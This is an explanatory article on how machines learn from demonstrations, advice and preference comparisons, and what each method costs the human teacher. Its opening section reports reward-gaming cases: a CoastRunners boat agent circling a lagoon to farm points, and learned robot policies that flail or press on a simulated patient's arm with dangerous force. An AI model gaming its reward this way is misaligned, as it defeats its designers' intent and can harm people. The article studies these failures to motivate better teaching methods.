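# Teaching machines by demonstration, advice and preference: how each works and what it costs the human teacher

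## Why teach by example instead of writing a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. At each step the agent is in a state, which is a description of its situation, and takes an action, which changes the state. In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. For a robot arm, the state might consist of the angles of its joints and the positions of nearby objects, and an action might be a small turn of its motors. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task.

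The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step. The agent is trained to maximize the total over the whole trajectory, which researchers call the return. They usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. A learning algorithm typically starts from a more or less random policy, collects trajectories, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. No step in this procedure takes into account what the person who wrote the reward function intended.

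A person who wants a machine to do something can write a reward function, or can teach the machine by showing the behaviour, commenting on its attempts, or saying which of two attempts is better. A reward function may take only a few lines of code, and an agent can practise against it millions of times without further help. The case for teaching is that those few lines are often wrong and take experts a lot of work to repair.

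OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example of a reward that fails to match its designers' goal. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

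The learning had worked, since circling was the better policy under that score. DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps as well as for the final result. Designers shape rewards because an agent that steers at random may never cross a finishing line, and a reward given only at the line would then teach it nothing. But rewards along the way can change which policy is best. One safe form of shaping gives the agent reward for moving to a more promising state and takes it away when the agent moves back, so that circling earns nothing, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave new reward on every lap.

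### How practitioners write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and changed the reward. Seven had changed the function after seeing an agent exploit a loophole in it, and thirteen because the agent's performance levelled off too low. Only four had seen no suboptimal behaviour after training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked self-driving car researchers how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had also adjusted the function by hand until the car drove acceptably.

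Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants, mostly doctoral students, had all researched or used reinforcement learning or taken a thorough course in it. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world named Hungry Thirsty, for 40 dollars and the chance of a 10-dollar bonus. The agent exists for 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible fed. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again. Participants wrote a reward function by choosing just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

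Even so, 53 per cent of the participants submitted a reward function that did not encode the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the functions were correct, but only 47 per cent were correct when the two were as far apart as possible. An agent that perfectly maximised one of the faulty functions would have done something its designer did not want.

The recordings of participants thinking aloud point to a cause. Most participants (83 per cent) chose rewards by judging how good each state was, while only 30 per cent remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. These numbers rank the situations sensibly, but as a reward function they make standing at the water and drinking for ever the best policy. For a rough comparison,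 suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps, and even if it gets −1 for one step each time thirst returns, it averages nearly 0.2. A lucky trip to the food earns 2.7 on the way out, perhaps 10 for ten steps of eating, and −9 on the thirsty walk back, which totals 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step.

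The second fault, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting, is that a reward function can work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by how well agents learned from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A designer who has found a good reward by trial and error may therefore have to start again after changing one of the learner's settings.

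The participants had an hour to work on a toy problem. Many could have avoided trouble by rewarding only the steps on which the agent was fed, since every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97 per cent added shaping. To some extent, the study therefore measured a bad habit. Still, the participants were trained in the field, and a real task seldom comes with a correct measure of success that the designer could copy.

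### Rewards written by language models

Language models have since taken over much of the drafting. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of the task, and had it write 16 candidate reward functions. Their system trained an agent on each, kept the function whose agent scored best, and sent it back to GPT-4 with a summary of how each part of the reward had developed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 revisions. Five rounds of this and five separate runs make 400 candidates per task. The tasks were 29 simulated robot problems with reward functions by the researchers who had built them, and the machine-written functions did at least as well on 24. (The paper's abstract has them "outperform" the experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, a figure that seems to count ties as wins.)

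This saves a lot of expert time compared with Hungry Thirsty, whose participants each tried about four reward functions in their hour. But a person still has to provide the score that Eureka uses to choose between candidates, and Ma and colleagues grant that this score may not match what people want, or may not exist for open-ended tasks. As a remedy, they had a person watch the results of a simulated humanoid learning to run and write comments, which replaced the automatic summary. Twenty people then compared videos of this runner with videos of the one that had the best automatic score. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which was slower but had a visibly steadier gait.

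Eureka's successors have the same difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on a shared protocol across 21 simulated tasks, with a current model, Claude Opus 5, writing the rewards. Most searches trained 40 policies each. Two of the authors also watched recordings and rated whether the agent had done the task and whether it had done it in the way they expected. For walking and crawling humanoids, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the available benchmark reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural because the bodies flailed. Ratings from two authors are thin evidence on a matter of taste, but the researchers also scripted policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned comparable reward. In a simulated care task, where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one high-scoring policy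 at some point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Some newer methods do without a benchmark score. According to the same paper, REvolve (2025) ranks candidates by people's choices between videos, which again requires a human teacher, while RDA (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to rate frames from each recording. RDA's weakness is that much of what matters isn't visible on video. Human ratings of success from video agreed well with the benchmark on table-top manipulation (correlation 0.78) but poorly on the care tasks (0.36), where success depends on contact force. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesizes that a model judging the same video will also misjudge the care tasks.

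Checking a finished reward function takes human judgement too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers practitioners a metric that compares a person's preferences among behaviours with those the function implies. The paper warns that the result can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that because a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, the agent should treat it as evidence of what the designer wants and act cautiously in new types of situation. If a written reward is only evidence, an agent can also learn from other evidence, some of which is much easier for people to give.

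### A mug of coffee

Suppose a robot arm must carry a mug of coffee from a kitchen counter to a desk, past an open laptop and a person sitting next to it. This scene combines two examples from robotics. In *Learning Robot Objectives*, an arm moves someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, and in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches an arm to keep its distance from a laptop.

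A written reward for this job might subtract a point for every second the trip takes, and also subtract points for tilting the mug, passing over the laptop or coming close to the person. Whoever writes it has to set the size of each penalty, which means deciding, for example, how many seconds of delay another five centimetres of clearance is worth. Hardly anyone could say, but the laptop's owner can recognise a bad path when the mug is above the keyboard.

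The owner could guide the arm round the laptop by hand, keeping the mug upright. This is a demonstration, a trajectory the teacher produces to show the wanted behaviour. A learner can imitate the recorded movements, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that would explain them.

The owner could also give advice while the arm moves by itself. Advice may be approval or disapproval (pressing a red button as the mug nears the keyboard), a suggested action ("left here"), or an instruction in words ("keep the coffee away from the laptop"). Pushing the arm aside while it carries the mug is a correction, which changes what the learner is doing and is partly a demonstration.

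In a preference comparison, the owner watches two recorded trips of a robot arm, one straight across the laptop and one around it, and picks the better one. A learner can use many such choices to fit a reward model, which is a learned reward function. The owner doesn't touch or steer the arm, so she needs no skill in moving it, but someone or something has to produce the two trips first.

### People as noisy choosers

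A learner that treats any of this as evidence needs an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want. It would be simplest to assume that they always pick the best option, but people slip, get bored and misjudge. The usual assumption is noisily rational choice: people choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

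P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

or, for short, P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × reward). The number β measures how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever its reward, and as β grows towards infinity the best option becomes certain.

Suppose the trip around the laptop has a reward of 2 for the owner and the trip across it has a reward of 1. With β = 1, she picks the trip around with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. With β = 3, the probability is about 0.95. For a given β, only the difference between the two rewards matters, so if they were 2 and 1.9, her choice at β = 1 would be close to a coin toss, at 0.52.

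The learner reverses this calculation to infer the owner's rewards from her choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: that she cares about the laptop and has the rewards just given, or that she cares only about speed and the rewards are swapped. After she picks the trip around the laptop once, the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.73. If she makes the same choice in a second, independent comparison, the probability rises to 0.88, and after a third to 0.95.

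Jeon and colleagues add that the formula covers far more than comparisons, provided one can say what the options were. A comparison has two options. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the teacher could have produced; in a correction, all the pushes she could have given; and in an instruction, all the things she could have said. The teacher sees both options in a comparison, but in a demonstration the learner has to guess what she was choosing from, and it may guess wrong. If an owner leads the arm in a jerky line because it is too heavy for her to move smoothly, the learner could wrongly infer that she preferred the jerky line to a smooth one.

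Another weakness is that the learner's reward function may be unable to express what the person wants. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) consider a person who wants a robot to carry cups close to the table, when the robot's model has no term for height above the table. The person pushes the arm down, and an ordinary learner attributes the push to whichever motive in its model fits best, even if none fits well. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β, a measure of how well the reward explains the person's input, along with the reward itself. A low β under every hypothesis suggests that the model lacks something, and the learner can then give the input less weight. They acknowledge that the method cannot always tell a missing motive from a clumsy push, and a learner may need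 much more input to distinguish them.

### What teaching costs

Teaching takes time, bodily effort, mental effort, skill and money, and the word teacher cost will stand for all of these. For any one of them, in its own unit, a simple sum serves:

teacher cost = set-up cost + number of items × cost per item

An item is one demonstration, piece of advice or comparison. The set-up cost covers whatever comes before the first useful item, such as buying a control device, learning to guide the arm, or writing instructions for the people who will judge. The sum is approximate because the fiftieth item may take a tired teacher more time or effort than the fifth.

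A comparison takes seconds and a demonstration may take minutes, but a comparison also carries less information. Jeon and colleagues show this in a small grid world with a rug to avoid and a goal to reach. One comparison, between two paths that both end at the goal, rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug but gives no information about the goal. One demonstration rules out those functions and also the ones under which reaching the goal is bad, because the teacher could have gone elsewhere and did not.

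An answer to a question with two options can at best halve the set of remaining reward functions, so identifying one among a thousand takes about ten perfect answers. If each answer is right only 73 per cent of the time, as with β = 1 above, it carries about 16 per cent as much information as a perfect one, and the learner needs more than 60 answers on average, even with ideally chosen questions. Real learners do not ask ideal questions, and their reward functions may have thousands of adjustable numbers or far more.

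With invented but plausible figures for the mug, suppose the owner needs 30 minutes to learn to guide the arm and then gives ten demonstrations at two minutes each, for a total of 50 minutes. Comparisons might take five minutes to explain and 15 seconds each. If 100 are enough, she spends 30 minutes. If the learner needs 300, she spends 80 minutes, which is longer than demonstrating took, even though each demonstration takes eight times as long as a comparison. The two methods take the same time at 180 comparisons.

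## What a learner does with demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use a demonstration. The learner uses the recorded states and the teacher's actions to fit a policy that predicts the action from the state. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function, which the learner then practises maximising. Both methods require the same kind of work from the teacher, but they differ in how much they need and in what goes wrong when she demonstrates something other than what she wants.

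### Behavioural cloning step by step

The data for cloning are pairs of a state and an action. If the owner of the coffee mug guides the arm through ten two-minute trips, and the robot records its state and action ten times a second, she produces 12,000 pairs.

Next, the designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly a policy predicts the recorded actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the most basic one, the share of recorded steps at which the policy picks a different action from the teacher's. The logarithmic loss is more common in practice. The policy assigns a probability to every action, and each step adds log(1/p) to the loss, where p is the probability it gave the teacher's action. With natural logarithms, a step adds 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Designers use the same loss to train language models to predict the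 next word of a text. When an action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, they often use the squared distance between the predicted action and the teacher's.

The last component is a set of candidate policies, usually all the possible settings of a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. An optimisation algorithm changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Training needs no reward function, and the learner does not have to act until training is over.

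An early case is ALVINN, a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), learned from simulated pictures of roads. Generating 1,200 of these took about six hours of computing, and the network did badly on real bends that were sharper than the simulated ones. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau then replaced the simulator with a human driver. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the training program adjusted some 5,000 weights so that the output peaked at the person's steering direction. After about five minutes, or a third of a mile, the network could drive by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's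 top speed, even on stretches of road not used in training.

Pomerleau saw that a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of how to get back there. Sooner or later the network steers slightly wrong, the van drifts to one side, and the camera shows a view that no demonstration covered. He created the missing examples with software that shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and changed the driver's steering direction to one that would bring the van back. Each camera image then gave 15 examples instead of one. This worked because simple geometry is enough to calculate the view from half a metre further left and the right response to it. There is no such formula for calculating the forces a robot would have sensed if it had pushed a plug into a socket at a slightly different angle, or what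 the teacher would have done about it.

### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm this kind of drift can do. Suppose an attempt lasts T steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that the cloned policy departs from the teacher's action with probability ε, averaged over the states that the teacher visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

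expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the teacher + T²ε

If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be only Tε. The second factor of T arises because a mistake can take the learner into unfamiliar states, where nothing guarantees that it will choose well again. A single mistake may then lead to errors on all the remaining steps.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy copies the teacher correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. If each mistake affected only its own step, an attempt would lose a tenth of a step on average. But if the first mistake ruins the rest of the attempt, as when the arm knocks the mug over, the average loss is much larger. This can happen at any of the 100 steps, with a chance of about 1 in 1,000 at each, and on average about 50 steps remain to be lost. The expected loss is therefore about 100 × 0.001 × 50 = 5 steps, or 4.9 after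 allowing for the fact that only the first mistake counts. With T = 200 and the same ε, the expected loss is nearly 19 steps, almost four times as much for a task twice as long.

The bound allows for 10 lost steps at T = 100, twice the figure just calculated, because mistakes need not be spread evenly. If they all fall on the first step, an average rate of 0.001 over 100 steps means a 10 per cent chance of going wrong immediately and losing all 100 steps. Ross and colleagues cite problems that reach this worst case, so no better bound of this form can hold for every task. In many tasks, though, a competent agent could get back on course within a few steps. The number of lost steps can then grow in proportion to T, provided the learner knows what to do in the states that its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, has the teacher label those states.

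### How many demonstrations a long task needs

The bound takes the error rate as given, whereas a teacher would like to know how many demonstrations to record. In the standard analysis ε falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so T²ε stays constant only if n grows with T². Foster and colleagues show that cloning can escape this growth. For a learner trained with the logarithmic loss, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

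teacher's expected return − learner's expected return ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) ÷ n

Here R is the largest total reward possible in one attempt, and N is the number of policies in the family the learner chooses from. The result also extends to infinite families. T does not appear in the bound, so if the task gives a single reward of 1 at the end, its length does not affect the number of demonstrations needed. If the task gives up to 1 at every step, R equals T, and the loss grows with T instead of T². With a million candidate policies, a single reward of 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 140/n, so 1,400 demonstrations keep the loss below a tenth of the reward. Such guarantees are conservative, and far fewer demonstrations may be enough.

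The proof considers whole attempts. The learner and teacher follow the same trajectory until the first step at which they choose differently. The chance that they ever choose differently is therefore the same whether it is measured over the learner's attempts or the teacher's, so the teacher's recordings are enough to bound it. Whatever happens after that step, the learner can lose at most R.

A human teacher may not meet the conditions. The family has to contain the teacher's policy, and it won't if, for example, she reacts to a sound and the robot has no microphone. The policy also has to share its weights across all steps, because the T² growth returns if each step has separate weights. And the teacher has to be deterministic, but people rarely do the same thing every time they are in the same state. For teachers who vary their actions, Foster and colleagues prove that some tasks with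 a reward at every step require a number of demonstrations proportional to T², even if the learner can question the teacher during training. The loss then shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

Their experiments fit the theory, but the teachers were neural networks and the learners had the same architecture, which ensured that the family contained the teacher's policy. Longer attempts did not noticeably increase the loss as a share of the teacher's reward in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game BeamRider. They did increase it in a task of closing open brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex policy.

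The walking task has continuous actions, for which the general theory is much less favourable. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that a learner cannot hope to match a real number exactly. It might predict a steering angle of 10.01 degrees where the teacher chose 10, and it makes small errors like this at practically every step. Its performance depends on whether these errors die away or build up. They construct tasks in which the errors build up exponentially with the number of steps, T. In these tasks, up to a ceiling, the learner's error when it acts is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error it could achieve on the teacher's data. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

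In these tasks, any disturbance dies away quickly both when the system runs by itself and when the teacher controls it, but the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. The construction has two systems, each with a teacher whose control suits it, and the demonstrations do not show which one the learner faces. Control that steadies one system can make the other unstable. The learner could avoid this risk by doing nothing, but then it would fail to imitate the teacher. No way of processing the demonstrations helps as long as the result is a simple policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the current state and adds at most a fixed kind of random noise.

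More complicated policies can avoid this exponential growth in error. With action chunking, the policy outputs a short sequence of actions and completes it before observing the state again. A diffusion policy generates each action by gradually refining random noise, so the variation in its actions can depend on the state. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard systems, ordinary cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. They also prove that ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path, which fits Pomerleau's experience with shifted images. But for inherently unstable systems, they construct cases where every method based on demonstrations alone fails.

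The table shows what these results imply when a task grows from 100 to 200 steps and the expected loss must stay the same. Each demonstration takes twice as long, so total recording time grows by twice the factor that the number of demonstrations does. The last row assumes that the error on the teacher's data falls in proportion to 1/n.

| Result | Number of demonstrations | Teacher's recording time |
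|---|---|---|
| T²ε bound of Ross and Bagnell, ε proportional to 1/n | 4 times | 8 times |
| Foster and colleagues, deterministic teacher, one reward per attempt | unchanged | 2 times |
| Foster and colleagues, deterministic teacher, reward at every step | 2 times | 4 times |
| Foster and colleagues, teacher who varies, reward at every step, worst case | 4 times | 8 times |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, continuous actions, simple policy, worst case | about 130 times | about 260 times |

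### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

A learner that knows what the teacher was trying to achieve can work out what to do in states she never showed. This is the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng introduced a version called apprenticeship learning in 2004. In it, the designer describes each trajectory by a few features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights the learner does not know. For the mug, the features might be how many seconds the trip takes and how many of those seconds the mug spends above the laptop.

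The learner begins by averaging each feature over the demonstrations. Suppose the owner's trips last 12 seconds on average and never cross the laptop, while the learner's current policy takes 13 seconds and spends half a second above it. If the true weights were −1 for each second of travel and −4 for each second above the laptop, the learner would score 3 points less than the owner, 1 for the extra second of travel and 2 for the half second above the laptop. If its averages matched hers on both features, it would score the same as her whatever the weights were, so it can do as well as she does without ever finding out what she cares about.

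The algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the teacher outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin and training a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights. It stops when no choice of weights gives the teacher more than a small advantage.

Many different policies can match the same averages. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing among them by the principle of maximum entropy: of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the teacher's averages, take the one that is otherwise the least committed. When actions have predictable effects, it has the form

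P(trajectory) proportional to exp(weighted sum of the trajectory's features)

This is the formula for noisily rational choice, with β absorbed into the weights. The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. It compares the teacher's average for each feature with the average its current weights predict, and adjusts each weight in proportion to the difference. The two averages are equal for every feature when the likelihood is at its maximum, so maximising likelihood also matches the features.

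The demonstrations may not determine the reward itself. Say the arm can make only two trips, one straight across the laptop in 8 seconds and one around it in 12. In ten demonstrations, the owner goes around eight times and across twice. These demonstrations are most probable if the trip around has a probability of 0.8, which means that its reward exceeds the other's by the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The penalty for crossing the laptop minus four times the penalty per second must therefore equal 1.39. Many pairs of penalties satisfy this equation, such as 0.1 per second with 1.79 per crossing, or 1 per second with 5.39 per crossing.

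This matters when the situation changes. Suppose someone moves a chair, and the way around now takes ten seconds longer than the way across instead of four. Under the first pair of penalties, the arm still goes around 69% of the time, but under the second it carries the coffee over the laptop 99% of the time. A few demonstrations with the chair in its new place would help the learner choose between the two pairs, but another hundred in the old layout would not.

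No set of demonstrations completely removes the ambiguity about the reward. Ng and Russell observed in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good and so is consistent with any demonstration. The safe form of shaping, in which going in circles earns nothing, adds to the ambiguity. It leaves the best policy unchanged, so a learner cannot tell from a demonstration of that policy whether the reward function includes the shaping.

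The teacher benefits because a roughly correct reward carries over to new situations, and because the learner can discover by practice how to recover from its own mistakes. Foster and colleagues cite several analyses in which long tasks are less of a problem for a learner that knows how its actions change the state, or can try them out. The practice is essential because the exponential bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner has only the recordings.

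Practice also takes human work. An arm that practises with real coffee spills some, and someone has to refill the mug and put it back. A simulator avoids the mess, but someone has to build it and make it behave like the real arm. Demonstrations can help with that too. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) cites work on autonomous helicopters in which researchers used pilots' flights both to infer the reward and to learn how the helicopter responds to its controls.

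Someone also has to choose the features, which requires some of the expert work that demonstrations were supposed to save. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a method from 2016, doesn't need hand-picked features. It trains a classifier to tell the learner's steps from the teacher's and rewards the learner for steps that the classifier wrongly classifies as the teacher's. The method can work with few demonstrations but needs a lot of practice.

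### When demonstrations misstate what the teacher wants

Both approaches treat the teacher's behaviour as a fair guide to what she wants, but sometimes she lacks the skill to show it. Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2024), in *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing*, give the example of inserting a part into a tightly fitting hole. Precise insertion is hard to demonstrate, and the robot also has to see what to do after a failed attempt. A learner may not be able to tell from a recording of the whole task that the second try was a response to the failure of the first. Barekatain and colleagues recommend demonstrating the reaching, moving and inserting separately, along with the recovery moves, though this takes the teacher more effort. Demonstrations of familiar tasks can also be unreliable, and Bıyık, in *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction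 with Humans*, gives driving as an example.

A competent driver may also demonstrate a style she would not choose as a passenger. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove a simulator through 14 traffic situations, such as merging onto an expressway and turning at lights. In a later session, each student sat as a passenger while the simulated car went through six of these situations in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and the student's own. The researchers did not tell the students that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out the jitter so that nobody would recognise it. They scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections.

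On average the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, but most thought they were choosing their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they judged most like theirs, but the style they judged most like theirs correlated at only 0.40 with how they had actually driven. Depending on the task, 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their own driving. One student said a replay of their own driving left more room than they would have left.

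The study is small. The preference for more defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks analysed, and the pooled test used about 60 choices from 15 people, so the choices were not all independent. The simulator gave no sensation of motion, and participants could choose from only four styles, so they could not show what they would ideally have liked. Still, if the finding holds, more demonstrations would not make the car suit these people better, because inverse reinforcement learning would only estimate more precisely how they drive.

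People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people performing a task with people teaching it by demonstration. In two experiments, the teachers changed their behaviour systematically, as the researchers had predicted with a model in which teachers choose demonstrations for what an observer will infer from them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe how pauses, repetitions and exaggerations take on meaning once both sides understand that the action is meant to convey something. An owner who just wants her coffee might guide the arm past the laptop with a few centimetres to spare. If she is teaching, she may swing it round in a wide arc to show that the laptop matters.

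Demonstrations meant to teach seem to help inverse reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues found that even standard algorithms, which don't account for the teacher's intent to teach, learned better from them. A cloned policy, however, would presumably copy the wide arc on every trip. A teacher may therefore need to be told to perform the task exactly as she wants it done if the learner will clone her, but to make her reasons visible if it will infer a reward.

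Demonstration has some advantages over words when the teacher and learner see different things, as a person and a robot with a fixed camera usually do. *Show or Tell?* found that in a cooperative teaching game, such a mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, but that demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

### Learning from poor demonstrations

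Random slips are the easiest fault to deal with. A learner that assumes noisily rational choice allows for some of them. If the owner's two trips across the laptop were slips, they reduced the estimated difference in reward between the trips but did not reverse it. In cloning, designers can give doubtful demonstrations less weight in the loss or omit them. In Pomerleau's work, the driver sometimes briefly steered the wrong way. His program trained on a stock of 200 road scenes and discarded five at random with each new camera image, so that the wrong examples could not accumulate. Such remedies work if errors are rare or cancel out, or if someone can identify the bad demonstrations.

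In 2019 Brown and colleagues published T-REX, a method that can outperform its teacher. A person ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and the learner fits a reward function that tends to give the better trajectory of each pair the higher total. It then practises to maximise that reward. If the owner's three trips took 30, 24 and 18 seconds and she ranks them in that order, the learned reward may favour a 12-second trip, which is faster than any she demonstrated. On Atari games and simulated control tasks, the resulting policies often outperformed the best demonstration. But the learner can also extrapolate too far. None of the three trips was fast enough to spill the coffee, so the learner can't work out from the ranking when to stop speeding up.

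A follow-up called D-REX removes the need for a person to rank the demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, adds increasing amounts of random noise to that policy, and assumes that the noisier trajectories are worse. This is plausible as long as the policy without noise does clearly better than chance. But the ranking always puts the trajectories closest to the teacher's behaviour at the top, so it cannot reveal a mistake the teacher makes every time.

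To correct a consistent fault, the learner needs a model of how the teacher goes wrong. If designers knew that people follow the car in front 20 per cent more closely than they would like as passengers, they could adjust for it. They cannot get that figure from the demonstrations alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone does not separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Someone who always does what best serves her aims would produce the same trajectories as someone with the opposite aims who always does what serves them worst. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the absurd one, because it is about as simple as the sensible one. The learner has to assume something about how people err, or use other evidence, such as the owner's opinion of the trips she has just recorded.

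## Demonstrating physical skills: bodies, devices and prices

Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both start from recorded states and actions. These were easy to record in Pomerleau's van because the driver and the network steered the same vehicle. A person who wants to teach a robot arm to carry a mug needs a way to turn her movements into the robot's, and every device for this loses part of what she does. The devices also differ greatly in price and in how long people can tolerate using them.

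### What each device records

In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task. Motors support the arm's weight while sensors record the angle of each joint many times a second. She needs no control device, and the recording contains only movements the arm can make. She can also feel through the arm when the mug touches the desk. But the cameras film her hands and sleeves, which will be absent when the robot works alone, so researchers sometimes replay the movement without her to get clean images. A force sensor may also combine the force of her push with the force from the desk. And since guiding one arm often takes both hands, she can hardly guide two arms at once, let alone their fingers.

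Teleoperation means driving the robot through a remote control device. The recording combines the robot's state with images from cameras, which are often mounted on the robot (Potter, *How to Train Your Robot*, 2026). Each action is typically a set of joint angles. The data fit the robot's abilities closely because they come from the same machine. The teacher's setup varies much more than the robot's.

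The simplest control device is a joystick. Placing a mug takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation, and controlling the gripper takes a seventh. A stick that tilts along two axes sets only two of these at a time, so the teacher presses a button to switch between, say, moving the hand and turning it. As a result, she splits a movement that people make in one go into stages. A cloned policy would copy the stages and possibly the pauses for the button.

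Paired arms remove this problem. The teacher moves a small leader arm, and a follower arm copies its joint angles. ALOHA, a design that Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, has two leaders and two followers, so one person can hold a cup with one hand and open its lid with the other. She sets all the joints at once without thinking about any of them. She does not feel what the follower touches, but the recording still contains some information about the force. When the follower presses on a table, it cannot reach the leader's position, and its motors push harder as the gap between the two grows. ALOHA records the leader's angles as the actions because the follower's angles would be nearly the same for a firm press and a light touch.

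A virtual reality system tracks the teacher's hands, and software calculates the joint angles that will put the robot's hands in matching positions. For *Circuit training*, Ruwitch (2026) watched a 20-year-old at a training centre west of Shanghai use a headset and two hand controllers to make a wheeled robot pick up paper cups and drop them in a bin. A colleague put the cups back on the counter for the next round, so each demonstration occupied two people. Other centres add a motion-capture suit. *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs*, from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a humanoid in Wuhan that makes a cup of coffee by copying the arm and hand movements of the trainer next to it.

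With a hand-held gripper, the teacher does the job herself, using a copy of the robot's hand, and no robot has to be present. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which Stanford researchers published in 2024. It is a two-fingered grabber with a camera on it, and the recording shows where the grabber went, how far it opened and what was in front of it. The teacher feels the object's weight and resistance through the handle, although a basic version doesn't record forces. The recording also doesn't account for the rest of the robot. If the teacher reaches round the back of a shelf in a way that the robot's arm cannot follow, the demonstration is useless for that robot.

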